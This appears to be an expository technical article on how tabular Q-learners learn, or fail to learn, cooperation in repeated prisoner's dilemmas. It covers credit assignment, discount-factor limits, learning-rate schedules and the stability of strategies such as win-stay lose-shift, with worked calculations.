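# Tabular Q-learning and cooperation whose payoff comes late: credit assignment, discounting and remedies

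## Repeated dilemmas, Q-tables and late payoffs

In Q-learning, a computer program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. In the tabular form, the program keeps a Q-table, which holds an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation, and it corrects one estimate after each action. Researchers have had such programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma since the 1990s. Interest has grown because economists fear that pricing algorithms of this family could learn to keep prices high together. This concern motivates *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026).

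Cooperation in a repeated dilemma is hard for a tabular Q-learner to learn because it lowers the learner's payoff immediately and raises it only later, sometimes much later, and only if the partner responds. Pairs of Q-learners often end in mutual defection, although both would get far higher payoffs by cooperating. The explanation starts with the game's payoffs and the learning rule.

### The donation game

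Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the actor an amount c and gives the partner a larger amount b; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, use this donation game as their basic two-player dilemma. With b = 5 and c = 1, a player's payoff in one round takes one of four values:

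| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 4 | S = −1 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 0 |

R, S, T and P traditionally stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated versions usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here 8 > 4), which ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other (Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou, 2011, *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*).

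In this game, a player always earns exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating (5 instead of 4 if the partner cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects). If the players meet only once, neither has a self-interested reason to cooperate, so both get 0 when they could have had 4 each.

Repetition can make defection less rewarding because the partner's next move can depend on the player's last one. If the partner cooperates until the player first defects and never again afterwards, a player who always cooperates collects 40 over ten rounds, while one who always defects collects 5 in the first round and nothing after that. The defector is ahead by 5 to 4 after one round but behind by 5 to 8 after two. More generally, the folk theorem shows that mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium in the infinitely repeated game, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.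 The theorem does not establish whether a learner that starts with an empty table will reach such an equilibrium.

### Strategies as rows of a table

Most studies of Q-learners in this game give them a memory of one round. The state, which is what the learner observes before it acts, is then the previous round's outcome: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the learner's own move written first. A deterministic memory-one strategy assigns one action to each state, so there are sixteen such strategies, and four of them matter most.

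| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then always defects. In the memory-one version, cooperation can resume only if both players cooperate by accident in the same round. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects after they differed.

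The differences show when two players with the same strategy are cooperating and one of them defects by mistake. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and their average payoff falls from 4 to 2 per round. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked which of all sixteen strategies are the best reply to themselves in every state. Always defect is unconditionally, and grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are if the learner gives enough weight to future payoffs. Tit-for-tat is not, except in a knife-edge case. A far-sighted learner facing tit-for-tat earns more by cooperating after every outcome than by retaliating, because retaliation sets off alternating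 defections.

### The learning rule

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, submitted in May 1989. In a memoir, *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls reading a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson on learning to balance a pole, and looking for a theory of why their algorithm worked. The theory was dynamic programming, which calculates the best course of action when one knows exactly how the world behaves. Watkins asked whether an animal without that knowledge could find the same answer by learning from one experience at a time, and one-step Q-learning was the simplest method that did so.

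After each action the learner changes a single entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state before the action, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, so in this game it is the larger of two entries. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, which adds a discounted estimate of future reward to the reward just received. The bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap that one update closes. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small α preserves more of the learner's past experience. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

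Two updates by hand show the rule at work. Let α = 0.1, the value in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, and let γ = 0.9. All eight entries start at zero, the partner plays tit-for-tat, and both players defected in the last round. The learner's two entries for DD are tied, so it picks at random, and suppose that it cooperates. The partner, copying the earlier defection, defects. The learner receives −1 and moves to state CD:

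Q(DD, C) ← 0 + 0.1 × [−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = −0.1

In the next round the partner copies the learner's cooperation. The entries for CD are tied too, and suppose that the learner cooperates again. It receives 4 and moves to CC:

Q(CD, C) ← 0 + 0.1 × [4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.4

The partner cooperated in the second of these rounds because the learner had cooperated in the first, but the update credits the payoff of 4 entirely to the learner's action in the second. Q(DD, C), the entry for the earlier cooperation, is −0.1, lower than the 0 for defecting in the same state.

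Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. Q-learning handles it by bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate from the next instead of waiting for the full outcome. When the learner next cooperates after DD and lands in CD, the target will include the new entry of 0.4 for CD, but will still be negative, at −1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.64. The estimate for cooperating after DD then falls a little further, to −0.154. The target turns positive only once the larger entry for CD exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

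A learner that always took its best-rated action would by now have stopped cooperating after mutual defection, and the estimate would never recover. Q-learners therefore need some exploration. Under the ε-greedy rule, the learner acts at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. Since a random choice between two actions falls on the better-rated one half the time, the worse-rated action has probability ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the learner gives cooperation another trial on about one visit to DD in twenty. (Some experiments instead use Boltzmann exploration, in which an action's probability rises smoothly with its estimate.)

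### Discounting and the effective horizon

A reward that arrives s steps from now has a weight of γ^s. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.35, so a gift of 5 from the partner is worth about 1.74 now. The weights of all future steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. It is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The horizon is only a rough guide, since at γ = 0.9 the rewards beyond the first ten still carry about 35% of the total weight.

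Permanent mutual cooperation, at 4 per round, is therefore worth 4 × 10 = 40 to a learner with γ = 0.9. The formulas that Usui and Ueda derive make it possible to fill in the whole of a correct Q-table. Against a partner who plays win-stay lose-shift, the donation game gives these values:

| State | Q(s, C) | Q(s, D) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 40 | 37.4 | C |
| CD | 31.4 | 36 | D |
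| DC | 31.4 | 36 | D |
| DD | 40 | 37.4 | C |

The right-hand column is win-stay lose-shift. The entry of 37.4 after CC comes from defecting once for 5, getting 0 in a round of mutual defection, and then returning to cooperation: 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 40. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating on the next reward but 2.6 less over the long run, which a learner can see only once it has good estimates of what follows.

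Usui and Ueda also ran the learning process, with slightly different payoffs (T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0), α = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and a Q-table initialized to zero. Against a fixed win-stay lose-shift partner at γ = 0.9, the learner learned the same strategy, and its estimates approached the theoretical values over some 100,000 steps. The entry for cooperating after CD converged more slowly because the learner seldom tried that action. Against grim trigger, several entries stayed wrong because the partner never cooperated again after one exploratory defection, so the learner could no longer revisit states in which the partner had cooperated.

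Those failures are consistent with the conditions under which Q-learning is known to converge. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the learner keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and lowers its learning rate on a suitable schedule. The proof also assumes a fixed world, in which the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the present state and action and do not change. A learner that observes the last round faces such a world if its partner plays a fixed memory-one strategy, but not if the partner is also learning and so changing its strategy.

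### The first experiments

Sandholm and Crites (1996) already showed the difference between fixed and learning partners in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They matched Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against one another. The learners differed in how many past rounds they observed, how long they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a lookup table or in a recurrent neural network, which can in principle carry information forward from any earlier round.

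Every learner learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. Sandholm and Crites explained that playing another learner was harder because the opponent's adaptation kept changing the environment and because the opponent, unlike tit-for-tat, did not begin with a policy designed to encourage cooperation. Learners with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. The lookup-table result is still used as a reason to choose tables for small games, as in the work of Vassiliades and colleagues, but a comparison with the simple recurrent networks of 1996 is weak evidence about modern networks.

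Waltman and Kaymak (2006) report in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that the learners in one of these experiments, which had no memory of earlier rounds, always learned to defect. A memoryless player has a single state, so its next move cannot depend on its partner's last one. It can neither punish defection nor reward cooperation, which leaves permanent mutual defection as the only equilibrium. Waltman and Kaymak also prove, however, that memoryless pairs can settle on cooperation under some exploration rules and payoffs. The experiment still shows why the content of the state matters, because a learner cannot connect a later payoff to a player's action unless the state carries some trace of that action.

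### Three kinds of lateness

The payoff from cooperation can be late in three senses, and each defeats a tabular Q-learner by a different mechanism.

The payoff may come some steps later in the same episode, which is a run of rounds after which the environment resets. (Watkins and Dayan use "episode" for a single step.) Suppose the partner repays a cooperative act ten rounds later and the state records the debt. The repayment is then part of the sum that the Q-table estimates, but each update carries value back by only one state. The repayment of 5 must therefore pass through a chain of entries before it reaches the entry for the cooperative act, whereas the cost of 1 registers immediately. Watkins describes this "slow back-chaining" of value outward from the goal in half-finished learning on a grid of 500 by 500 cells. Discounting also shrinks the repayment at every step, and if γ is low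 enough, even a perfectly accurate table will favour defection.

A different problem arises when the payoff falls in a later episode. For example, a partner might open each new twenty-round game by cooperating if the learner cooperated in the last round of the previous one. That last round has no next state, so the update target is the reward alone, and defection always earns 1 more than cooperation. Longer training and a discount factor close to 1 don't help, because the sum that the Q-table estimates stops when the episode resets. The partner's cooperation does produce a reward in the new game, but the update credits it to the learner's actions in that game.

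Some payoffs do not exist until the partner has learned to respond. If the partner is a second Q-learner whose table currently prescribes defection in every state, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and changes none of the partner's moves in the rounds that follow. A falling estimate for cooperation therefore accurately reflects the partner's current behaviour. Cooperation would begin to raise the learner's payoff only after the partner had met enough of it to revise its own table. The update has no term for that revision, because an ordinary Q-learner is a naive learner, one that treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Passing credit back faster would not help, and might only make the learner settle on defection sooner. Pairs of learners do sometimes escape mutual defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses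 how ε-greedy learners with one-step memory can come to cooperate when each plays against a copy of itself.

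## How a delayed payoff travels back through a Q-table

Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof covers a repayment that comes later in the same episode, provided the partner's strategy is fixed and the state records the debt. But it gives no upper bound on the number of episodes the learner needs. By contrast, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) include a finite amount of experience in their definition of credit assignment in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

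When a single cooperative act is followed by a wait and the learning rate is constant, the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to the delay. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) argues that the number of updates grows exponentially with the delay, which is too pessimistic for this case. Exponential slowness comes from learning rates that fall too fast and from payoffs that the learner can reach only through a long run of exploratory acts.

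### A repayment ten rounds later

Suppose an episode has eleven rounds, numbered 0 to 10. In round 0 the learner either defects and gets nothing for the whole episode, or cooperates, losing 1 immediately and receiving 5 from its partner in round 10. In the rounds between, the learner has only one move available and receives nothing. The state records how many rounds remain until the repayment. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth −1 + 0.9^10 × 5 ≈ 0.74 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating has the higher value in a correct table.

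Let α = 0.1 and let every entry start at zero. In the first episode in which the learner cooperates, the entries for rounds 1 to 9 stay at zero, because each target adds a reward of zero to a next entry of zero. Only the entry for round 10 changes, to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The last three entries then develop as follows:

| Cooperative episodes so far | Entry for round 8 | Entry for round 9 | Entry for round 10 |
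|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.126 | 1.355 |
| Correct value | 4.05 | 4.5 | 5 |

Each update uses the next round's value from the previous episode, because the learner has not yet reached that round in the current one. The repayment's effect therefore moves back one entry per episode. It reaches the entry for the cooperative act in the eleventh episode and adds about 0.00000000002 to it. By then the cost of cooperating has lowered that entry to −0.69.

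### How small first updates add up

Theorem A8 of the RUDDER paper describes this first arrival in general. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and the only reward, r, comes at the end of the episode. The entry i steps before the last one receives its first update no earlier than episode i, counting the first episode as episode 0, and that update is α^(i+1) × r. Discounting, which the formula leaves out, multiplies this by γ^i. For α = 0.1 and i = 10, the first update is 10^−11 of the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates one-step methods need grows exponentially with the delay.

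The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because later updates are far larger than the first. Write q(i, n) for the entry i steps before the last one after n episodes. On a fixed chain, the learning rule becomes

q(i, n) = (1 − α) q(i, n − 1) + α γ q(i − 1, n − 1)

for every entry except the last, whose target is r itself. Apart from the factor γ, the same recursion governs a coin that lands heads with probability α. At least i + 1 heads come up in n tosses if the last toss is tails and the earlier tosses already supplied i + 1, or if the last toss is heads and the earlier ones supplied at least i. The solution is therefore

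q(i, n) = γ^i × r × P[Binomial(n, α) ≥ i + 1].

The first two factors are the entry's correct value, and the probability is the share of that value learned so far. The formula reproduces the small table above: after three episodes, the entry for round 9 holds 2.8% of 4.5, or 0.126. For the entry ten steps back, with α = 0.1, the shares are:

| Episodes on the chain | Share of the final value learned |
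|---|---|
| 11 | 0.000000001% |
| 50 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 150 | 89% |
| 200 | 99% |

The first update is tiny because it corresponds to eleven heads in eleven tosses, which has probability α^11. After 100 episodes, there are about 140 trillion ways to place the eleven heads among the tosses, which makes up for the smallness of α^11. The coin needs (i + 1)/α tosses on average to produce i + 1 heads, here 110, and the entry passes half of its final value at about episode 107. The wait grows roughly linearly with the delay rather than exponentially, so doubling the delay to twenty steps roughly doubles the wait, to about 207 episodes.

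The learner must pick up slightly more than half of the repayment's value before the entry for cooperating turns positive, because the repayment has to offset the immediate loss of 1. At γ = 0.9 the repayment is worth 1.74 in round 0, so the threshold is 57%, which the learner reaches after about 113 cooperative episodes. After an ε-greedy learner first cooperates, the entry is −0.1, and the learner cooperates only when it explores until the entry turns positive. At ε = 0.1 it cooperates in one episode out of twenty, so 113 cooperative episodes take roughly 2,300 episodes in total. This is slow for a choice between two actions in an unchanging environment, but feasible.

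Arjona-Medina and colleagues make their argument for a learner that moves through random sequences of states. They treat a path that never varies as a separate case, citing a result by Beleznay and co-authors that the learning time is then "superquadratic" and not exponential if the learning rate is fixed. Learning time on the chain grows at a similar rate when counted in single updates instead of episodes, since a longer chain needs more episodes and each episode contains more updates.

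Random paths slow the process, but randomness alone doesn't make the wait grow exponentially with the delay. Suppose the learner could be in any of ten equally likely states in each round between the cooperative act and the repayment. It then updates a given intermediate entry in only one episode out of ten, so on average the value moves back as if α were ten times smaller. The wait is about ten times longer, but it still grows in proportion to the delay. For exponential growth, the number of states at each step would have to multiply with each added round of delay, as it can when the state is a complete record of past moves.

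The learning times in the RUDDER paper fit this account better than the claim of exponential growth. On one tabular task, Q-learning needed an average of 66,141 episodes at a delay of 10 steps, 171,572 at a delay of 20 and 466,531 at a delay of 40. The first doubling of the delay multiplied the learning time by 2.6, and the second by 2.7. Under exponential growth, the second factor would have been the square of the first, about 6.7.

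A second task, Trace-Back, has the same structure as cooperation with a late payoff. The learner moves on a grid, and one particular pair of opening moves brings −50 immediately and +150 at the end of the episode, while any other opening brings +50 and nothing later. At the decisive step, the estimated difference between the right move and the others starts at about −100 and must become positive. Q-learning needed 44,017 episodes at a delay of 10 and 186,874 at a delay of 20, a factor of 4.2. Part of that increase probably comes from the larger grid used for longer delays. These learners also had eligibility traces, which let one reward update several earlier entries at once, so the figures do not measure plain one-step learning. They do show that learning can take a very large number of episodes even when that number grows only polynomially with the delay.

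### Learning rates that fall too fast

The convergence proof requires the learning rate to decrease over time, and an obvious schedule is 1/n at the nth update of an entry. The entry is then the average of all its targets so far. This is a poor choice on the chain, because most of the early targets are zeros computed before any information about the repayment had arrived, and the average gives them the same weight as later, better targets.

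When the learning rate is 1/n, the coin lands heads with probability 1/n on toss n. The expected number of heads after n tosses is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows only like the logarithm of n, so collecting eleven heads takes on the order of e^10 episodes. The entry ten steps back reaches half of its value after about 24,000 episodes, compared with 107 at a constant rate of 0.1. With a delay of twenty steps, it takes about 530 million episodes at the 1/n rate and 207 at the constant rate. Each further step of delay multiplies the time at the 1/n rate by roughly e, or 2.7.

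Here the growth really is exponential. This is the other result of Beleznay and co-authors that the RUDDER paper cites. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, prove the corresponding result for discounted problems, where the effective horizon replaces the chain's length. With a learning rate of 1/t, the bound on convergence time is exponential in the horizon, and a simple example shows that this is unavoidable. With a slower-falling rate of 1/t^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1, the bound is polynomial in the horizon.

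In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) set the learning rate at the tth update to (H + 1)/(H + t), where H is the length of the episode. The rate starts at 1 and falls slowly while t is small compared with H, so recent targets count for more than old ones. On the chain of eleven rounds, this schedule would bring the first entry to half its value in fewer than 20 episodes, and on a chain of twenty-one rounds in fewer than 40. Most experiments with pairs of Q-learners avoid the problem more simply, by keeping α constant.

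### Payoffs that require a run of cooperation

So far the learner has had to cooperate only once, but some partners require more. A partner might, for example, start to cooperate only after the learner has cooperated ten times in a row, reset its count at any defection, and continue to cooperate for as long as the learner does. In the donation game at γ = 0.9, the ten unreturned gifts reduce the learner's payoff by 6.5 and the mutual cooperation that follows adds 13.9, both discounted to the start. A correct table, with the length of the current run as its state, would therefore give cooperation the higher value throughout.

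An ε-greedy learner is unlikely ever to find this out. Each unreturned gift earns −1, so cooperation soon has a lower entry than defection in the states the learner has tried. The learner then cooperates with probability ε/2, and the probability of D such acts in a row is (ε/2)^D. For ε = 0.1, this is one in 8,000 when D = 3, one in 3.2 million when D = 5, and about one in ten trillion when D = 10.

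The learner does slightly better at the start, because a state in which it has never cooperated has two tied entries, which gives cooperation an even chance. But it can reach the later states only through earlier ones where it has already lost reward by cooperating, so each additional act still makes the search roughly twenty times longer. More exploration helps only up to a point. Even a learner that always acts at random needs an average of 1,024 attempts to complete ten cooperative acts, and each additional act doubles that number. It would also have to stop exploring eventually to benefit from what it had found.

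This obstacle is separate from the slow movement of value through the table. Before the first complete run, there is no positive reward to pass back, so even a method that updated all ten entries at once would not help. After the first success, the entry for the last cooperative act turns positive first. The learner can then choose that act without exploring, so the next success requires one fewer exploratory act.

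Jin and colleagues give the worst case for episodes in general, measured by regret, the total reward that a learner forgoes compared with an optimal policy. If ε-greedy Q-learning starts with a table of zeros, regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps taken until the learner has taken on the order of A^(H/2) steps, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. With two actions, this is about a thousand steps for 20-step episodes, but about 10^15 for 100-step episodes.

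Their remedy changes how the learner explores but largely keeps the one-step update. Every entry starts at H, the largest total reward an episode can give when each reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner always takes the action with the highest entry, and each update adds a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of times it has tried that action in that state. The learner therefore favors untried actions until experience lowers their entries. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) call the general idea optimistic exploration in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

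Jin and colleagues prove that, with these changes, regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps, multiplied by a polynomial in H and in the numbers of states and actions. With the partner who wants ten gifts, such a learner would work through the run systematically, because the next untried gift would always have a high entry. The proof covers a partner with a fixed strategy. It also depends on a state that records the length of the run, because otherwise the learner could not tell the ninth gift from the first.

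### Skipping the chain

The Monte Carlo method avoids the slow passage through the table by waiting until the episode ends and then updating each entry toward the full discounted sum of rewards that followed. In the example with one repayment, this sum is always −1 + 1.74 = 0.74 for cooperation. The first update raises the entry to 0.07, above the 0 for defecting, so the learner prefers cooperation after one trial instead of 113. The entry reaches half of its final value after seven trials, whatever the delay.

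The example makes the method look better than it would in a real repeated game, because nothing else happens between the cooperative act and the repayment. In a real game, the sum includes the payoffs of all the rounds between, most of which don't depend on the first choice. Suppose the partner also tosses a fair coin in each of rounds 1 to 9 and gives the learner 5 if it lands heads, regardless of what the learner did in round 0. These gifts add equally to the value of cooperating and of defecting, so the correct choice doesn't change. But each toss has a variance of 6.25, and after discounting, the nine tosses give the sum a variance σ² of 22.7, or a standard deviation of 4.8, while the repayment the learner is trying to detect is worth γ^D × b = 1.74.

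Averaging reduces this noise. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare two kinds of average in their analysis of bias and variance. A plain average of n sums has variance σ²/n, which goes to zero. An average with a constant learning rate forgets old samples, and its variance settles at

σ² α/(2 − α).

At α = 0.1 this variance is σ²/19, so the estimate for cooperation keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 1.09. That is less than the repayment of 1.74 but more than the 0.74 that remains after the cost. The entry for defection fluctuates just as much. If the learner updated both entries equally often, it would rank them wrongly about 30% of the time. An ε-greedy learner would probably rank them wrongly more of the time, because it seldom updates the entry it currently ranks lower, so an estimate for cooperation that is too low by chance persists.

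One-step updates accumulate less of this noise. The RUDDER paper splits the variance of a sampled return into three parts: randomness in the immediate reward, randomness in the next state and action, and the expected variance of everything after that. A Monte Carlo update contains all three. A one-step update replaces the rest of the episode with a stored estimate, which removes the third part from that update. Noise from later rounds still arrives through the stored entries, but the learner has already averaged it there over many episodes. With the same nine coin tosses and the same α, the one-step estimate for cooperation settles at a standard deviation of about 0.63, a little over half the Monte Carlo figure.

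Q-learning's estimate can therefore stay wrong for a long time, while Monte Carlo's is right on average but noisy. Which is better depends on the game. In the RUDDER task with a delay of 10, Monte Carlo learning took 10,921 episodes and Q-learning took 66,141. With a delay of 40, they took 56,945 and 466,531. Noise evidently slowed learning in that task less than the chain of updates did.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also argue that delay harms Monte Carlo learning exponentially. A random reward late in an episode adds variance to the entries of every earlier state that can lead to it. By their Theorem A10, the number of these entries grows exponentially with the delay at first, then only linearly once nearly all the earlier states are affected. In a grid world with a fixed policy and delays of 5 to 30 steps, they found that the number of high-variance entries did grow exponentially. Where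 each state has a single predecessor, as on the chain, the number rises by only one per step. The decision whether to cooperate also depends on just two entries, so the variance of each matters more than the number affected. Without discounting, every coin toss between the act and the repayment adds 6.25 to that variance, which therefore grows in proportion to the delay.

A smaller learning rate makes either kind of estimate steadier but slows learning. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the standard deviation of the Monte Carlo estimate from 1.09 to 0.34, safely below 0.74, and the method still learns half of the value in about 70 cooperative episodes. For one-step learning on the chain, the same change raises the wait from about 110 cooperative episodes to about 1,100. Averaging also cannot restore a repayment that discounting has made small. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the Monte Carlo noise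 levels off at 1.18 as the delay grows, while each additional round cuts the repayment's value by another tenth.

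## How the discount factor limits the delay that cooperation can survive

A learner that assigned credit perfectly would still defect if the payoff from cooperating came late enough. Suppose a cooperative act costs c now and brings b from the partner D steps later, with no other consequences. A fully accurate Q-table values the act at −c + γ^D b, so cooperating is the better choice only if

γ^D b > c.

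Taking logarithms gives the longest delay that cooperation can survive:

D < ln(b/c) / ln(1/γ).

With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 15.3. The gift is therefore worth making if the repayment comes fifteen steps later, but not if it comes sixteen steps later. Solving for γ instead shows how patient the learner must be for a given delay, since γ has to exceed (c/b)^(1/D):

| Delay D | γ must exceed | Effective horizon at that γ |
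|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.984 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0.9984 | 620 |

For γ close to 1, ln(1/γ) is nearly equal to 1 − γ, so the longest delay is about ln(b/c) effective horizons. This is 1.6 horizons when the gift is worth five times its cost, but only 0.4 when it is worth one and a half times its cost. The limit grows slowly with the size of the gift because it depends on the logarithm of b/c. At γ = 0.9, doubling b from 5 to 10 adds less than seven steps, whereas keeping b at 5 and raising γ to 0.99 increases the limit from 15 steps to 160.

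Cooperating gains little when the delay is close to the limit. At fifteen steps the gift has a net value of only 0.03, and a one-step learner would have to pass back 97% of the repayment's value before cooperation had the higher value in its table.

The same condition applies to cooperation that continues from round to round. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger but responds to a defection only D rounds later. A learner that starts to defect saves c in each of the D rounds before the response, then gets 0 instead of b − c in every later round. It gains c(1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ) and loses γ^D(b − c)/(1 − γ). The loss exceeds the gain exactly when γ^D b > c. In the ordinary repeated game, the partner responds in the next round, so D = 1 and the condition is γ > c/b.

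### Which cooperative strategies are stable

So far the partner's strategy has been fixed. If the partner is also a Q-learner, its strategy depends on its own table, and cooperation lasts only if both tables keep supporting it. Geng and colleagues derive a test that starts with a fixed strategy for each player and the correct Q-values for each against the other. If the strategy's action has the strictly higher value in every state, for both players, the two tables form a stable equilibrium, meaning that after a small disturbance, further updates will on average bring them back.

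The proof depends on the gap between the two Q-table entries for each state. As long as every entry has moved by less than half the smallest gap, the best action in every state stays the same, so neither player's strategy changes. Each learner then faces a fixed environment, and ordinary Q-learning corrects its errors. The result concerns average updates at a small learning rate, so a run of unusual rewards can still push one entry past the other.

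When exploration is rare, the test gives the following conditions. The examples use b = 5 and c = 1, and the last column gives the value that γ must exceed.

| Setting | Cooperative strategy | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner every round | Grim trigger | γ > c/b | 0.20 |
| Same partner every round | Win-stay lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |
| Changing partners who see a player's reputation with probability q | Cooperate with players in good standing | γq > c/b | 0.22 (q = 0.9) |
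| Environment that any defection degrades | Cooperate only while the environment is good | γ > c/b_A | 0.20 (b_A = 5) |
| Environment that any defection degrades | Always cooperate | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | 0.33 (b_A = 5, b_B = 2) |

Each condition compares the c that a player saves by defecting with what it loses afterwards. Against grim trigger, the player loses all future cooperation. Against win-stay lose-shift, it loses only one round of mutual cooperation, worth b − c, before the pair recovers. This weaker punishment requires a slightly more patient learner, and it fails at every γ below 1 if b is at most twice c.

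In the reputation model, a player who defects gets a bad reputation, and the next partner withholds b if they see it. A partner who does not see it assumes that the player is good, so the expected loss is qb. The agents in this analysis always defect against players with a bad reputation and learn only how to treat those with a good one. Geng and colleagues also examine eight richer reputation rules, under which a good player who defects against a bad one keeps its good reputation. When everyone's reputation is visible, all eight support cooperation if γ > c/b.

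In the changing environment, a gift is worth b_A in the good state and b_B in the degraded one. Mutual cooperation preserves or restores the good state, and any defection leads to the degraded one. This environmental penalty for defection means cooperation can be stable even if the partner cooperates in both states. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In a version where players contribute to a common pot, the chance of degradation equals the share of members who defect, so each member of a large group has less influence. With the parameters that Geng and colleagues simulate (γ = 0.999, and a pot that multiplies contributions by 2.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the degraded one), unconditional cooperation is stable only in groups of up to four.

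Tit-for-tat fails the test at every discount factor. A tit-for-tat partner repeats the learner's move one round later whatever happened before, so the advantage of cooperating over defecting is the same in all four states. Without exploration, it equals (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). This is positive when γ is above c/b, so cooperating is better even after the partner has defected, when tit-for-tat would retaliate. If γ is below c/b, defecting is better even after the partner has cooperated. Unconditional cooperation, a patient learner's best reply to tit-for-tat, isn't stable either, because the partner can then save c in every round by defecting, without losing anything later.

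Exploration shifts the thresholds. For win-stay lose-shift, the condition becomes

γ > c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)],

which is 0.317 in the donation game at ε = 0.1. Grim trigger acquires an upper limit as well, and at ε = 0.1 it is stable only for γ between 0.234 and 0.889. Above that limit, a learner does better by cooperating after a defection, in case its partner explores at the same moment and cooperation resumes, than by continuing to punish.

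### Where learners spend their time

Learners may not stay in a stable equilibrium for long. Always defect is stable at every γ, but when Geng and colleagues started pairs of Q-learners at γ = 0.999 with tables that favored defection, random fluctuations in the learners' estimates moved the pairs to win-stay lose-shift, another stable equilibrium.

Meylahn and Schäfer study learners that keep exploring and have a constant learning rate. These learners move indefinitely among the 256 possible pairs of memory-one strategies, so the useful measure is the share of time they spend cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, at a small enough learning rate, the learners keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy. The proof covers only extremely small rates (below 0.00000001 for the donation game at γ = 0.85), so the evidence for practical learning rates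 comes from simulations.

How long the learners stay in an equilibrium depends on how much their Q-value estimates fluctuate and how far an estimate must move before the best action changes. Meylahn and Schäfer consider only this distance, which they measure as the smallest gap between the two actions' Q-values in any state. They predict that cooperation will dominate when the gap is larger for win-stay lose-shift than for always defect.

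In the donation game the gap for always defect is c in every state. For win-stay lose-shift, the smallest gap occurs after CC and DD. A learner that cooperates there gives up c now and avoids a round of mutual defection next, so the gap is

γ(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c) − c.

Setting this equal to c gives the boundary

γ = 2c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)].

This is twice the threshold for stability. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, cooperation should dominate only above γ = 0.635, although win-stay lose-shift is stable from 0.317 (or from 0.25 when exploration is rare). At γ = 0.5, for example, its smallest gap is 0.575, compared with 1 for always defect, so learners should leave cooperation more easily than they leave defection. For other prisoner's dilemmas, the boundary is

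γ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

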